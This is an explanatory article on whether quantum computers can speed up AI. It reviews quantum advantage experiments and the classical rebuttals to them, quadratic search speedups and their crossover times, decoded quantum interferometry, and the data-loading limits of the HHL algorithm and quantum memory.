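Google's quantum chip took 200 seconds to complete a sampling task that the company estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, trace how the classical time then fell. Google's estimate assumed one particular algorithm, and another group soon estimated two and a half days on a supercomputer. Programs based on tensor networks later did the task in days on a small cluster of GPUs, then in hours, and then in minutes. Eventually, a classical computer produced better samples than Google's chip in less time.

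Many people stopped following the subject at that point. When Hangleiter informally asked other quantum researchers whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage, fewer than half thought so. He thinks it has been achieved, because better experiments followed. A Chinese team used 56 qubits in 2021. Google later reached 70 qubits and the Chinese team 83, both with lower error rates. Quantinuum ran random circuits on 56 trapped ions and then on 98, with an error rate of about 0.15% per two-qubit gate, a quarter of Google's in 2019. As far as Hangleiter knows, only the 2019 experiment has been fully simulated on a classical computer, though simulating the 56-qubit Chinese one seems feasible.

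Hangleiter compares these experiments to the tests of Bell's theorem in the 1980s, which convinced most physicists that entanglement was real despite some remaining loopholes. His case is fairly strong, but the scores of the hardest circuits still depend on extrapolation. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) reports a 61-qubit run that took 19 seconds of sampling. It also notes that classical algorithms can exploit noise, and that some can get a good score without actually doing the task. Both problems limit what any noisy experiment of this kind can show.

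Other claims of quantum advantage have held up less well. Hangleiter says that classical methods have simulated every photonic sampling experiment except a recent one. Qiu and colleagues say that classical programs also reproduced a 127-qubit simulation of interacting spins.

### Quantum Echoes

In October 2025, Google announced a different kind of task, called Quantum Echoes. The machine runs a random circuit forward, disturbs one qubit, and runs the circuit in reverse. Without the disturbance, every qubit would return to its starting state, so a measurement on another qubit shows how far the disturbance has spread. Physicists call the measured quantity an out-of-time-order correlator (OTOC). Google measured a second-order OTOC, which requires running the forward-and-back loop twice and depends on interference among many qubits.

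The hardest measurement used 65 qubits of Google's Willow chip. According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of quantum advantage claims, the measurement took 2.1 hours per circuit, compared with an estimated 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer. Google's figure of 13,000 times faster comes from this comparison.

The result is an average, a single number that should be the same on any good quantum computer, so another machine can check it, which is impossible with a list of random strings. Preskill points out in *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* that the check still requires another quantum computer, and that the argument that the task is hard for classical computers is heuristic.

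The claim has held up so far. *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026) covers the simpler first-order version, for qubits in a line. *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (2026) also covers the second order, but still only for a line, and Google's qubits form a two-dimensional grid. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) examines one of the methods that had done well against D-Wave and finds it infeasible here. At least one of its authors works at Google, so an independent attempt would be stronger evidence. Kammerlander and colleagues also see strong evidence that such measurements are typically hard for classical computers, as long as the circuits have the right size and depth.

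This experiment is the closest so far to being useful. Google suggests the same measurement could help determine molecular structures from nuclear magnetic resonance data. As a test, the team used the measurement to find an unknown parameter in a model of a physical system.

### IBM and the University of Chicago

On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a sampling experiment on 70 logical qubits. The experiment used 2,415 logical two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, and took about 15 minutes. In IBM's press release (2026), Jay Gambetta, who runs the company's research division, declared that the era of quantum advantage had arrived.

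The main novelty was a way to check the quality of the result without simulating the hard circuit. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, describe the procedure:

1. The team built a random circuit from Clifford gates only. Such a circuit is easy to simulate, so the team could measure directly how close the machine came to the right state. The fidelity was 0.32.
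2. They added 27 check qubits to the 70 qubits that held the data. Each check has a known result if nothing goes wrong.
3. They inserted 468 T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, but only in places where a T gate does not affect any of the checks. On this hardware a T gate needs no pulse of its own. The control software just shifts the phase of later pulses, so the gate adds practically no noise.
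4. They calculated how much fidelity the T gates could have cost. The answer was about 0.013 at most, which left a fidelity of at least 0.284 for the hard circuit, with 95% confidence.

This bound still depends on some assumptions about the hardware, but they are weaker than those behind the scores for random circuits. A fidelity of 0.284 is also more than a hundred times the fidelity Google achieved in 2019.

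#### Discarded runs

The machine detected errors but did not correct them, and the team threw away every run in which a check gave the wrong result. IBM's press release nevertheless called the experiment one of the largest demonstrations of error correction. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* also describes the runs as "post-selected". The method comes from Martiel and Javadi-Abhari (2025), who presented it as needing many fewer qubits and gates than error correction. The experiment used 97 physical qubits for 70 logical ones, far fewer than a surface code would need.

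The checks slow down sampling. Only about 6 runs in 10,000 passed all of them, so collecting the 2,051 samples took around 3.5 million runs. Compared with the same circuit without checks, the fidelity was 29 times higher and the rate of usable samples was 860 times lower.

Far fewer runs survive as circuits grow. If one run in 1,700 survives a circuit of a certain size, a circuit twice as large has twice as many chances to fail, so only one run in 1,700², or about 2.9 million, survives. Collecting the same number of samples would take about 19 days instead of 16 minutes, even if each run took no longer. However, Qiu and colleagues note that with r checks, at least one run in 2ʳ passes, because errors can cancel each other out in the checks. A large circuit with few checks would therefore still produce samples, but they would be worse. Martiel and colleagues themselves say that error detection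 cannot scale indefinitely. Error correction avoids this problem because the machine repairs errors and carries on, so the experiment provides little evidence about when a machine could run billions of gates.

#### The classical replies

In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, reported simulating the hard circuit by taking advantage of the qubits' layout. The 70 qubits formed a line, and each gate joined two neighbors. A normal simulation follows all the qubits forward in time. Manabe and colleagues instead started at one end of the line and worked along it, processing the complete history of one qubit after another. The largest table this requires has 2^(depth/2) entries, regardless of the number of T gates. At a depth of 70, that is 2³⁵ numbers, which fit into the memory of eight GPUs.

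On 256 GPUs, they calculated the ideal probabilities of all 2,051 published strings in 37.3 minutes. They estimated that producing samples of similar quality would take 10.6 minutes, less than IBM's machine needed. Their calculation also gave a score of 0.35 for IBM's samples, which fits the fidelity IBM had claimed. So the quantum computer had worked as described, but the estimate of what classical computers could do was wrong.

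IBM and Chicago then joined the ends of the line to make a ring. The new circuit had 64 qubits and 314 T gates, and Manabe and colleagues judged it beyond their method. But Qiu and colleagues sampled it with eight GPUs. Their run took 864 seconds and had a fidelity of at least 0.908, while the quantum computer took 870 seconds and had a fidelity of at least 0.349.

Qiu and colleagues think the checks themselves made the circuit easier to simulate. A T gate can only go where the checks would miss a certain kind of error, and good checks leave few such places, most of them near the end of the circuit. Of the 314 T gates, 278 were in the last ten layers and only one was in the first 50. T gates near the end add little to the computation a classical simulation requires. When the researchers moved some of them to the first half of the circuit, the required computation rose steeply.

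Within a week, the experimenters posted another version with 35 T gates in the first half. This version is beyond the methods of Qiu and colleagues, but it has fewer checks, and its guaranteed fidelity is lower, at 0.162. Qiu and colleagues do not claim that hardness and good checks must conflict, and a later design may combine them.

IBM's partners announced two other results on the same day as the original experiment. One followed the behavior of a repeatedly pulsed quantum system on up to 74 qubits, and the other measured the spread of information on 56 qubits. In both, the leading classical methods disagreed with one another in the hardest cases. The teams argued for the quantum results by showing that different hardware or noise-handling methods produced the same results.

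### Why this does not speed up AI

AI systems also draw samples. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one. Training has fitted those probabilities to an enormous amount of text, so the samples make sense. In random circuit sampling, which Hangleiter himself calls "(nearly) useless", the gates come from a random number generator, and the resulting strings carry no information about language, images or anything else that an AI system has to learn.

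The IBM experiment also produced only 2,051 strings of 70 bits in 16 minutes, or about 18 kilobytes of data. Even if sampling from random circuits were free and instantaneous, training an AI model would cost the same. Experiments in which a quantum circuit learns from data, and proofs of a quantum advantage on classical data, support different claims and have to be judged separately.

The most promising direct use for hard sampling is probably certified randomness, which lets a customer verify that random numbers from a remote computer are newly generated. This could be valuable in cryptography, but AI development already has enough random numbers.

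The experiments show that machines with 50 to 100 qubits behave as quantum mechanics predicts even when their states are too complicated for any known classical method to simulate, which some physicists had doubted. The hardware is also clearly improving. The Quantum Echoes result suggests that the first useful advantage will be in simulating quantum systems, a problem whose form already suits a quantum computer.

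These demonstrations also give a reason to distrust estimates of how long a classical computer would take. Google estimated 10,000 years for its task, but within a few years researchers had cut the time to minutes. IBM's claim for its original circuit held for only a few weeks. Better classical algorithms running on GPUs, the same chips that AI companies buy in huge numbers, overturned both claims. Any claimed quantum speedup for machine learning will face the same competition, from people with a much stronger commercial reason to beat it.

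The table shows where the claims stood in late 2026.

| Experiment | Task | Verified? | Useful? | Still standing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Wave Two, 2014 | random optimisation problems | yes | no, a benchmark | no speedup found |
| Google with D-Wave 2X, 2015 | optimisation problems designed for an annealer | yes | no, a benchmark | no, other classical programs were faster |
| D-Wave, 2025 | simulating spin glasses | on smaller cases | possibly, in physics | disputed; classical methods match part of it |
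| Google, 2019 | random circuits, 53 qubits | by extrapolation | no | no |
| Google, the Chinese team and Quantinuum, 2021 onward | random circuits, 56 to 98 qubits | by extrapolation and indirect tests | no | yes, though the 56-qubit circuit of 2021 may soon fall |
| Google's Quantum Echoes, 2025 | second-order correlator, 65 qubits | another quantum computer could check it | possibly, for molecular structure | yes |
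| IBM and Chicago, July 2026 | Clifford circuit with 468 T gates, 70 qubits | yes, fidelity at least 0.284 | no | no |
| IBM and Chicago, ring version | the same with 314 T gates, 64 qubits | yes, fidelity at least 0.349 | no | no |
| IBM and Chicago, latest version | the same with more early T gates, 64 qubits | yes, fidelity at least 0.162 | no | yes |
| IBM's partners, July 2026 | quantum dynamics, 56 and 74 qubits | by comparing several quantum runs | possibly, in physics | open |

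## Faster search and optimisation: why a quadratic speedup is often too small

In 1996, Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm that can speed up almost any problem in which a computer can check a proposed answer, including many problems in AI. But the speedup is only quadratic. In 2014, a contributor to an online forum argued that this was also the likely speedup for machine learning in general. Grover's algorithm saves time only on problems above a certain size, which depends on how slow the quantum steps are and how many processors are available for the competing classical computation.

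### Grover's algorithm on four items

Suppose a function returns 1 for one "marked" input among 00, 01, 10 and 11, and 0 for the other three. The task is to find the marked input by running the function. A classical computer needs up to three runs, or 2.25 on average, while Grover's algorithm needs one.

Zalka, in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, breaks each round of the algorithm into four operations. The function flips the sign of the marked input's amplitude. Then come a Hadamard gate on every qubit, a sign flip for every outcome except 00, and another Hadamard on every qubit. Together, these last three operations replace each amplitude with twice the average amplitude minus its old value. If the marked input is 10, the amplitudes change like this:

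| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal superposition | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| The function flips one sign | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| Twice the average minus the old value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After the sign flip, the average is ¼. The unmarked amplitudes become ½ − ½ = 0, the marked one becomes ½ + ½ = 1, and the machine reads 10 with certainty. A second round would bring the chance of reading 10 back down to 25%, so the operator has to know when to stop.

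With more items, the marked amplitude grows a little in every round. For N items, the chance of success after T rounds is

sin²((2T + 1)θ), where sin θ = 1/√N

For four items, θ is 30°, so one round gives a chance of sin² 90° = 1. For a long list, the chance gets close to 1 after about (π/4)√N rounds. A list of a million items takes about 785 rounds, compared with an average of 500,000 classical lookups.

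### Why no quantum algorithm does better

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved that any quantum computer needs on the order of √N queries for this task. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* dates their proof to 1994, so they proved the limit before anyone had found an algorithm that reaches it.

The proof compares a list with no marked item to a list with one marked item in an unknown place. To tell them apart, the computer's final states for the two lists must be clearly different. Each query acts differently on the lists only at the marked address, so it can increase the distance between the two states by at most twice the amplitude at that address. The squares of the amplitudes at all N addresses add up to 1, so a typical amplitude is no larger than 1/√N. After T queries, the states are therefore at most about 2T/√N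 apart, and T has to be comparable to √N before a measurement can reliably distinguish them. Starting with most of the amplitude on the marked address would reduce the number of queries, but that requires knowing the address in advance.

The speedup is quadratic because probabilities are the squares of amplitudes. When T is small, T classical guesses succeed with probability T/N, while T quantum queries succeed with probability about 4T²/N. Zalka later showed that Grover's algorithm is exactly optimal, so it can't be improved by even a small constant factor. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) concludes from this that a faster search has to change the problem, for example by asking only which part of the list contains the marked item.

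All this applies to unstructured search, where the only way to learn about the function is to run it. If a problem has a useful pattern, a quantum algorithm may exploit it to get a larger speedup, but a classical algorithm may exploit it too.

### Search problems in AI

Gabor, Sünkel and colleagues (2020), in *The Holy Grail of Quantum Artificial Intelligence*, matched twenty quantum algorithms to the stages of building a machine learning system, and found candidates for both modelling the data and training. Several kinds of AI task involve searching through many possibilities:

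- Planning means choosing a sequence of actions. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and Grover's algorithm would need about 8 billion rounds to find the only one that works.
- Combinatorial optimisation means finding the best arrangement of many parts, such as a schedule for computing jobs. D-Wave's annealers address the same kind of problem by a different method, so far without an established speedup.
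- Sampling means drawing examples from a complicated probability distribution, which some kinds of neural network require during training.
- Hyperparameter and architecture search means choosing the settings that developers fix before training, such as the step size or the number of layers.

AI programs rarely search blindly, though. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves and ignored most of the others. A quantum computer can still speed up some of these methods with amplitude amplification, a generalisation of Grover's algorithm. If a program finds a good answer in one in a million attempts, the quantum version needs about a thousand rounds. But the quantum computer has to run the whole program in every round, one slow logical gate after another.

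### The crossover point

Suppose a classical processor checks one candidate in time t_c, and P processors divide N candidates among themselves. They finish in N·t_c/P. A quantum computer takes about √N steps of length t_q. Both finish at the same moment when

√N·t_q = N·t_c/P, which means √N = P·t_q/t_c

The running time at that point is

√N·t_q = P·t_q²/t_c

Take a quantum step of 1 millisecond and a classical step of 100 nanoseconds, so that the quantum computer is 10,000 times slower per step:

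| Classical processors | Candidates at the crossover | Running time at the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁴ | 2.8 hours |
| 1 million | 10²⁰ | 116 days |

The quantum computer looks useful compared with a single processor, but hardly anyone would use just one for a hard search problem. The crossover time is proportional to the square of the quantum step time, so a quantum computer that is ten times faster shortens the crossover time a hundredfold.

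Adding quantum computers speeds up a search less than adding classical ones does. If P quantum computers divide up the list, each searches N/P candidates in √(N/P) steps, so the search is only √P times faster, or ten times faster with a hundred machines. The marked item's amplitude builds up over one long run, and splitting the search into short runs loses some of this build-up. Zalka proved that no other arrangement does better, even if the machines share entangled states. A hundred quantum computers would still cut the crossover with a million processors from 116 days to 28 hours, but this would require building a hundred error-corrected machines for one search.

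### Estimates with realistic hardware

Babbush, McClean, Neven and colleagues at Google's quantum laboratory did this calculation for a plausible early machine in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020). They assumed superconducting qubits, a surface code of distance 30 and one microsecond per round of error correction. A Toffoli gate then takes about 170 microseconds, mostly because of the magic state it uses up. They also assumed that a classical processor takes a whole clock cycle, a third of a nanosecond, to do the same work, which favours the quantum computer.

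In their most favorable example, checking a candidate takes only 100 Toffoli gates. A quantum step lasts 17 milliseconds and a classical one 33 nanoseconds, so the quantum computer beats a single processor core only on problems that take more than 2.4 hours. Against 3,000 cores, that threshold rises to nearly a year. They point out that the quantum computer would probably need thousands of cores just to decode its errors.

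Few useful functions are that simple, so they also considered a quantum version of simulated annealing, applied to a problem with 512 variables in which every pair interacts with a random strength. A quantum step takes 440 milliseconds and a classical one 7 nanoseconds. The quantum computer would need 320 days to overtake even a single classical core. By then, the classical program would have taken 4 × 10¹⁵ steps, and most problems of this size need far fewer. The quantum computer could be faster only on larger problems, which would take even longer.

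Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, asked how complicated the function could be if the quantum computer had to win within a million seconds, or about twelve days. They assumed a much better quantum computer, with 10,000 logical qubits, 10 microseconds per logical gate, and gates between any two qubits, all running at once. Its opponent was a single special-purpose chip with as many transistors as Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020. These are the most operations the function could use each time it runs:

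| Type of operation | Quadratic speedup | Cubic speedup | Quartic speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplication | 0.2 | 45,800 | 2.8 million |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 0.003 | 1,630 | 130,000 |
| Simple logic operation | 68 | 12.5 million | 712 million |

With a quadratic speedup, the function could not include even one multiplication, because its limit of 68 logic operations is not quite enough to add two 16-bit numbers. The limit would be higher if the function's operations had to run one after another, because the classical chip could not use its parallel circuits. But Hoefler and colleagues call this case extremely unrealistic, and even then the limit is only a few thousand 16-bit operations. They list many current approaches to machine learning training among the likely dead ends.

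Hyperparameter search is far beyond these limits, because checking one candidate means training a network. Suppose that training takes 10¹⁵ multiplications, which is about five seconds of work for an A100 and billions of times less than a large language model needs. Hoefler's quantum computer does 10,500 multiplications a second, so one check would take about 3,000 years. Grover's algorithm would need about 25 rounds to choose among a thousand candidates, and each round would include at least one such check.

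Both analyses describe particular machines, and hardware has changed since. But they leave out overheads that would slow the quantum computer further, and AI companies now have hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them faster than an A100. The conclusion therefore seems safe for tasks that are easy to split across many classical chips, which include most large searches. It is weaker for tasks made up of very simple steps that must run one after another.

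### Faster gates and larger speedups

Only much better hardware could change the result. Assuming a quadratic speedup and a thousand classical processors, Babbush and colleagues calculated that Toffoli gates ten times faster would cut the crossover for simulated annealing from 880 years to 8.8 years, and gates a hundred times faster would cut it to 32 days. Toffoli gates would then be about as fast as the easier Clifford gates, and a further tenfold gain would probably take a breakthrough. But simulated annealing can make good use of a million classical processors, which would raise the 32 days to 88 years. Babbush and colleagues also expected trapped-ion gates to be about a hundred times slower than superconducting ones, which would multiply the crossover time by 10,000.

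A larger speedup makes much more difference. If the classical computer needs Mᵈ steps where the quantum computer needs M, the crossover time becomes

t_q × (P·t_q/t_c)^(1/(d − 1))

For a quadratic speedup, d is 2 and the exponent is 1, which gives the earlier formula. For a cubic speedup the exponent is ½, and for a quartic one it is ⅓, so extra classical processors matter far less. Babbush and colleagues give these crossover times:

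| Speedup | Classical processors | Function with 100 gates | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 2.4 hours | 320 days |
| Quadratic | 1 million | 280 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 1 | 12 seconds | 58 minutes |
| Cubic | 1 million | 3.4 hours | 40 days |
| Quartic | 1 | 1.4 seconds | 2.9 minutes |
| Quartic | 1 million | 2.3 minutes | 4.9 hours |

The cubic and quartic rows for simulated annealing are hypothetical, since nobody knows of such a speedup for it. Quartic speedups are rare. One is known for tensor principal component analysis, which looks for a hidden pattern in a large multidimensional table of noisy numbers. As a data analysis task, it is closer to machine learning than most problems with large quantum speedups. Kammerlander and colleagues include it among the problems with concrete hard instances, but the pattern in that problem is planted in random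 noise, and real data may look quite different.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The outlook is the same for plain search. Bitcoin mining is a good test because miners try inputs to a scrambling function until one gives a suitable output, and the function is designed to have no patterns that would help them. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) calculates the resources needed to mine with Grover's algorithm using the surface code, and finds that classical hardware is still faster and cheaper.

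Two recent results are more encouraging, and both combine a quadratic speedup with a second quantum effect. One concerns 8-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to meet a long list of conditions. Each condition lists desired values for eight variables, at least one of which must match. For the hardest random problems, the running time of a leading classical program grows as 1.25ⁿ. The quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA) alternates between shifting the phase of each assignment according to how many conditions it breaks and mixing the assignments together. Its running time grows as 1.23ⁿ, or as 1.11ⁿ with amplitude amplification.

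Kammerlander and colleagues report a crossover for this method after about 15 hours, at 179 variables and with 74 million physical qubits. This is much better than the earlier analyses would suggest, but the machine is about 80 times the size of Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048. The speedup is also only slightly better than quadratic, since 1.25 is about 1.11 to the power of 2.1. By the formula above, using a thousand times more classical processors would push the crossover from 15 hours to about nine months. The evidence also comes from random problems, while classical programs do very well on the structured problems that come up in industry.

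The other result is about sampling, which classical programs often do with a Markov chain that proposes and accepts random changes, much as simulated annealing does. A quantum walk can speed up such a chain quadratically. In *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, Incudini and Mazzola (2026) use a quantum walk and also generate the proposed changes by simulating a quantum system, which finds useful changes more often. Their test problem, like Babbush's, has random interactions between all pairs of variables. They estimate that the two effects together give a sixth-power speedup, and that the crossover falls from about 1,000 years for the ordinary quantum walk to less than a day.

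If the sixth-power speedup is real, using a million classical processors would make the crossover only about 16 times later. But Incudini and Mazzola calculated the scaling exactly only for three to ten variables and extrapolated beyond that. The estimate of less than a day also assumes 20 nanoseconds per physical operation. The classical method in the comparison is a single chain that proposes completely random arrangements, which did best among the simple chains they tried at this temperature. Physicists have more sophisticated methods, such as running many linked chains at different temperatures, and a fair test would have to include them.

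### Decoded quantum interferometry

The most important new idea in quantum optimisation is decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), which Stephen Jordan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. *Benchmarking Techniques for Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (Bollmann and Hess, 2026) describes it as entirely different from both Grover-based search and tunable circuits such as QAOA.

DQI is for problems with more constraints than variables, where the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. It uses the quantum Fourier transform, the same tool as in Shor's algorithm, to make the amplitudes of good solutions reinforce each other. For this to work, the computer has to solve a decoding problem of the kind that comes up when a receiver repairs a damaged message. The constraints determine the error-correcting code, and the more errors the decoder can repair, the better the solutions. If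 there are m constraints, a random guess satisfies half of them, and the decoder can repair ℓ errors, the expected fraction of satisfied constraints is

(√(ℓ/2m) + √(½ − ℓ/2m))²

With no errors repaired, this is ½, no better than guessing. If ℓ is 5% of m, it is 72%.

The best example is optimal polynomial intersection. The task is to find a polynomial with n coefficients that passes through allowed values at as many of m points as possible. The numbers come from a finite field, so they wrap around like hours on a clock. Suppose m is ten times n, and half of all values are allowed at each point. The best known fast classical method makes the polynomial hit allowed values at n points and satisfies half of the rest by chance, for a total of 10% + 45% = 55%. DQI can use an efficient decoder for Reed-Solomon codes, a well-understood family, that corrects n/2 errors, or 5% of m, which gives the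 72% from the formula. No known classical method reaches this without exponential time.

This speedup is large enough to outweigh the slowdown from error correction. Kammerlander and colleagues cite an estimate of 5.72 million Toffoli gates for a problem that classical computers cannot solve, over a thousand times fewer than Gidney's method needs for RSA-2048. At 170 microseconds each, the gates would take about 16 minutes to run.

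Fitting a polynomial to data over a finite field only superficially resembles machine learning. A neural network learns by gradually reducing its error, but in a finite field a value close to the right one counts for no more than a value far from it. Kammerlander and colleagues see possible uses in coding theory and cryptography. For most other optimisation problems, the corresponding code has no helpful structure, and decoding it is as hard as the original problem.

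Several papers have since narrowed the range of promising problems. *Weighted performance bounds for decoded quantum interferometry with imperfect decoding* (2026) cites a paper by Parekh that finds no quantum advantage for MaxCut, a standard test problem that involves dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Kammerlander and colleagues hoped that quantum decoders would extend DQI to problems without algebraic structure. But *No Exponential Quantum Advantage for Decoded Quantum Interferometry with Local Quantum Decoders* (Augustino, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) studied random problems in which each constraint involves only a few variables. It found no exponential advantage for any decoder that works out each symbol from its near neighbours, including the leading quantum ones. Such an advantage would require an efficient decoder that uses information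 from the whole code. The constraints in planning and scheduling come from deadlines, capacities and costs, so they are unlikely to form a code that is easy to decode.

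## Faster linear algebra: getting data in and answers out

Neural networks rely on matrix multiplication, which is a linear algebra operation. In 2008, three researchers published a quantum algorithm for linear algebra whose speedup is exponential rather than quadratic, and most early hopes for quantum machine learning rested on it. But loading the data into the quantum computer and reading out the answer can take long enough to cancel the speedup. A 2018 result also showed that a classical computer could do one of the most promising tasks almost as well.

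### The algorithm of Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd

*Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) addresses the problem Ax = b, where the matrix A and the vector b are known and x is the list of unknowns. Fitting a line to data and working out the currents in a power grid are both problems of this kind. The algorithm, known as HHL, relies on the eigenvectors of A, which are the directions in which A only stretches or shrinks a vector, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Solving the equations means dividing the component of b along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue.

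Take the two equations 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ = 1 and 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ = 0, whose solution is x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = −0.5. The matrix has the eigenvectors (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 1, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue 0.5. HHL solves the equations like this:

1. Load b. The entries of b become the amplitudes of a quantum state. Here b is (1, 0), which is one qubit in state 0. A list of a billion numbers would take only 30 qubits.
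2. Estimate the eigenvalues. The computer imitates a physical system governed by A. The phase of each eigenvector then turns like the hand of a clock, at a speed set by its eigenvalue. The computer does this for a superposition of different times, and a quantum Fourier transform converts the speeds into numbers in a second set of qubits. This is called phase estimation. In the example, b is an equal mixture of the two eigenvectors, so the numbers 1 and 0.5 each have an amplitude of 0.71.
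3. Invert the eigenvalues. The computer rotates one extra qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is proportional to 1/eigenvalue. With a constant of 0.5, this amplitude is 0.5 for the first eigenvector and 1 for the second.
4. Undo the phase estimation and measure the extra qubit. It reads 1 with a probability of 62.5%, and if it reads 0, the run has failed. After a 1, the remaining qubit has amplitudes of 0.95 and −0.32, which is the solution (1.5, −0.5) scaled to length 1.

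Measuring this qubit gives 0 in 90% of runs and 1 in 10%. After enough runs, the user knows that x₁ is about three times as large as x₂ in magnitude, but not that they have opposite signs.

For N unknowns, the running time grows as

log(N) × s²κ²/ε

Here s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of A, and ε is the error allowed in the output state. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A large κ slows the algorithm in two ways, because small eigenvalues take longer to measure precisely and make step 4 fail more often. A good classical method, conjugate gradients, takes time proportional to N × s√κ × log(1/ε) for a common class of matrices. The quantum algorithm therefore scales exponentially better with N but worse with s, κ and 1/ε.

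Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision*, reduced the factor 1/ε to a power of log(1/ε). Preparing a very accurate state therefore takes little computation, but estimating a number from it still takes many runs.

Harrow and colleagues also proved that a system of equations can encode any quantum computation, including Shor's algorithm. A classical method that matched HHL on every suitable system could therefore simulate any quantum computer efficiently, which almost nobody expects. But equations that encode Shor's algorithm are very different from those in machine learning.

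### The fine print

Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, an essay that Nature Physics published as *Read the fine print* (2015), listed four conditions for an exponential speedup:

1. The computer can load b quickly. If preparing the state takes a number of steps proportional to N, the speedup is gone before the algorithm starts. The entries of b also have to be of roughly similar size, unless the memory holds extra information about where the large ones are. Otherwise HHL could find a single 1 among N zeros exponentially fast, which the proven limit on quantum search rules out.
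2. The computer can imitate the system governed by A quickly. This works if each row has few non-zero entries and the computer can look them up in superposition, and for a few other special kinds of matrix.
3. The condition number is small. If κ grows in proportion to N, so does the running time.
4. The user needs only a summary of x, such as the position of a very large entry or how closely x matches a given vector.

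*New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives an example of such a summary. If every unknown is 1 or −1, the output state can reveal what fraction of them are −1. Applying a Hadamard gate to every qubit makes the amplitude of the all-zeros outcome equal to the average of the unknowns. If 10% of them are −1, the average is 0.8, and a measurement gives all zeros 64% of the time.

Getting the whole solution requires running the algorithm at least N times. The table shows how this affects the running time when s is 10, κ is 100 and ε is 0.01. It leaves out constant factors and uses Aaronson's formula for the quantum running time, log(N) × κs/ε, which is more favorable to the quantum algorithm than the original formula.

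| Unknowns | Classical steps, full solution | Quantum steps, one run | Quantum steps, full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 million billion | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10²¹ |

For a billion unknowns, one quantum run takes over 200,000 times fewer steps than the classical method, but getting the full solution takes about 4,500 times more. At 170 microseconds per step, the time Babbush and colleagues assumed for a Toffoli gate, one run would last eight and a half minutes and the full solution would take 16,000 years. A classical chip doing a trillion steps a second would finish in less than a second, faster than even a single quantum run, so an exponential speedup has a crossover point too. With a million billion unknowns, one quantum run would take 14 minutes and the classical chip about eight days, though a thousand such chips would finish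 in 11 minutes.

When Aaronson wrote, he knew of one attempt to work out an application from start to finish. Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse had used HHL to calculate how smooth objects scatter radio waves. The object's shape determines the equations, so the computer can calculate the entries itself instead of loading them, and the user needs only a few numbers as output. But nobody could rule out an equally fast classical method for this restricted problem. Ten years later, Google researchers wrote in *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* that they knew of no paper with a promising real-world use of HHL whose speedup was more than quadratic.

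Machine learning problems meet these conditions less easily than problems involving radio waves do. No formula generates a collection of photographs or web pages, so the data has to be read from a memory.

### Quantum memory

In 2008, Vittorio Giovannetti, Lloyd and Lorenzo Maccone proposed quantum random access memory (QRAM) for this purpose. It takes an address in superposition and returns the stored values in a matching superposition. The memory is like a binary tree with the data at the ends of the branches. Ordinary memory sends a signal down one path, which passes through about 30 branching points if there are a billion entries. A superposition of all addresses has to go down every path at once, so every query involves all of the nearly one billion branching points.

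*QRAM* (Jaques and Rattew, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of QRAM. In an active QRAM, something outside the device, such as a laser pulse or an error-correction program, has to act on every branching point in each query. In a passive QRAM, once the signal has entered, it travels through without further control or energy.

An active QRAM for large data is self-defeating because correcting its errors takes enough classical processors to solve the problem without it. A QRAM holding a matrix with a billion entries, for example, needs around a billion small processors, which could divide up the matrix between them. Aaronson had noted in a footnote that a classical machine with a processor for every stored number can solve linear equations in about (log N)² steps. Jaques and Rattew extended the argument to a wide range of linear algebra problems. They found a possible quantum advantage only for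 sparse matrices, at a scale where wiring takes substantial resources but signals arrive instantly, and they considered this the least realistic case. *From Bits to Qubits* (2026), a review of ways to load data, similarly recommends judging a query against the classical computing that the same resources could have done.

A quantum computer can use fewer qubits by looking up data with an ordinary circuit, but the number of gates is then proportional to the number of entries. For ten trillion tokens of training text, at one Toffoli gate per token and 170 microseconds per gate, a single query would take 54 years.

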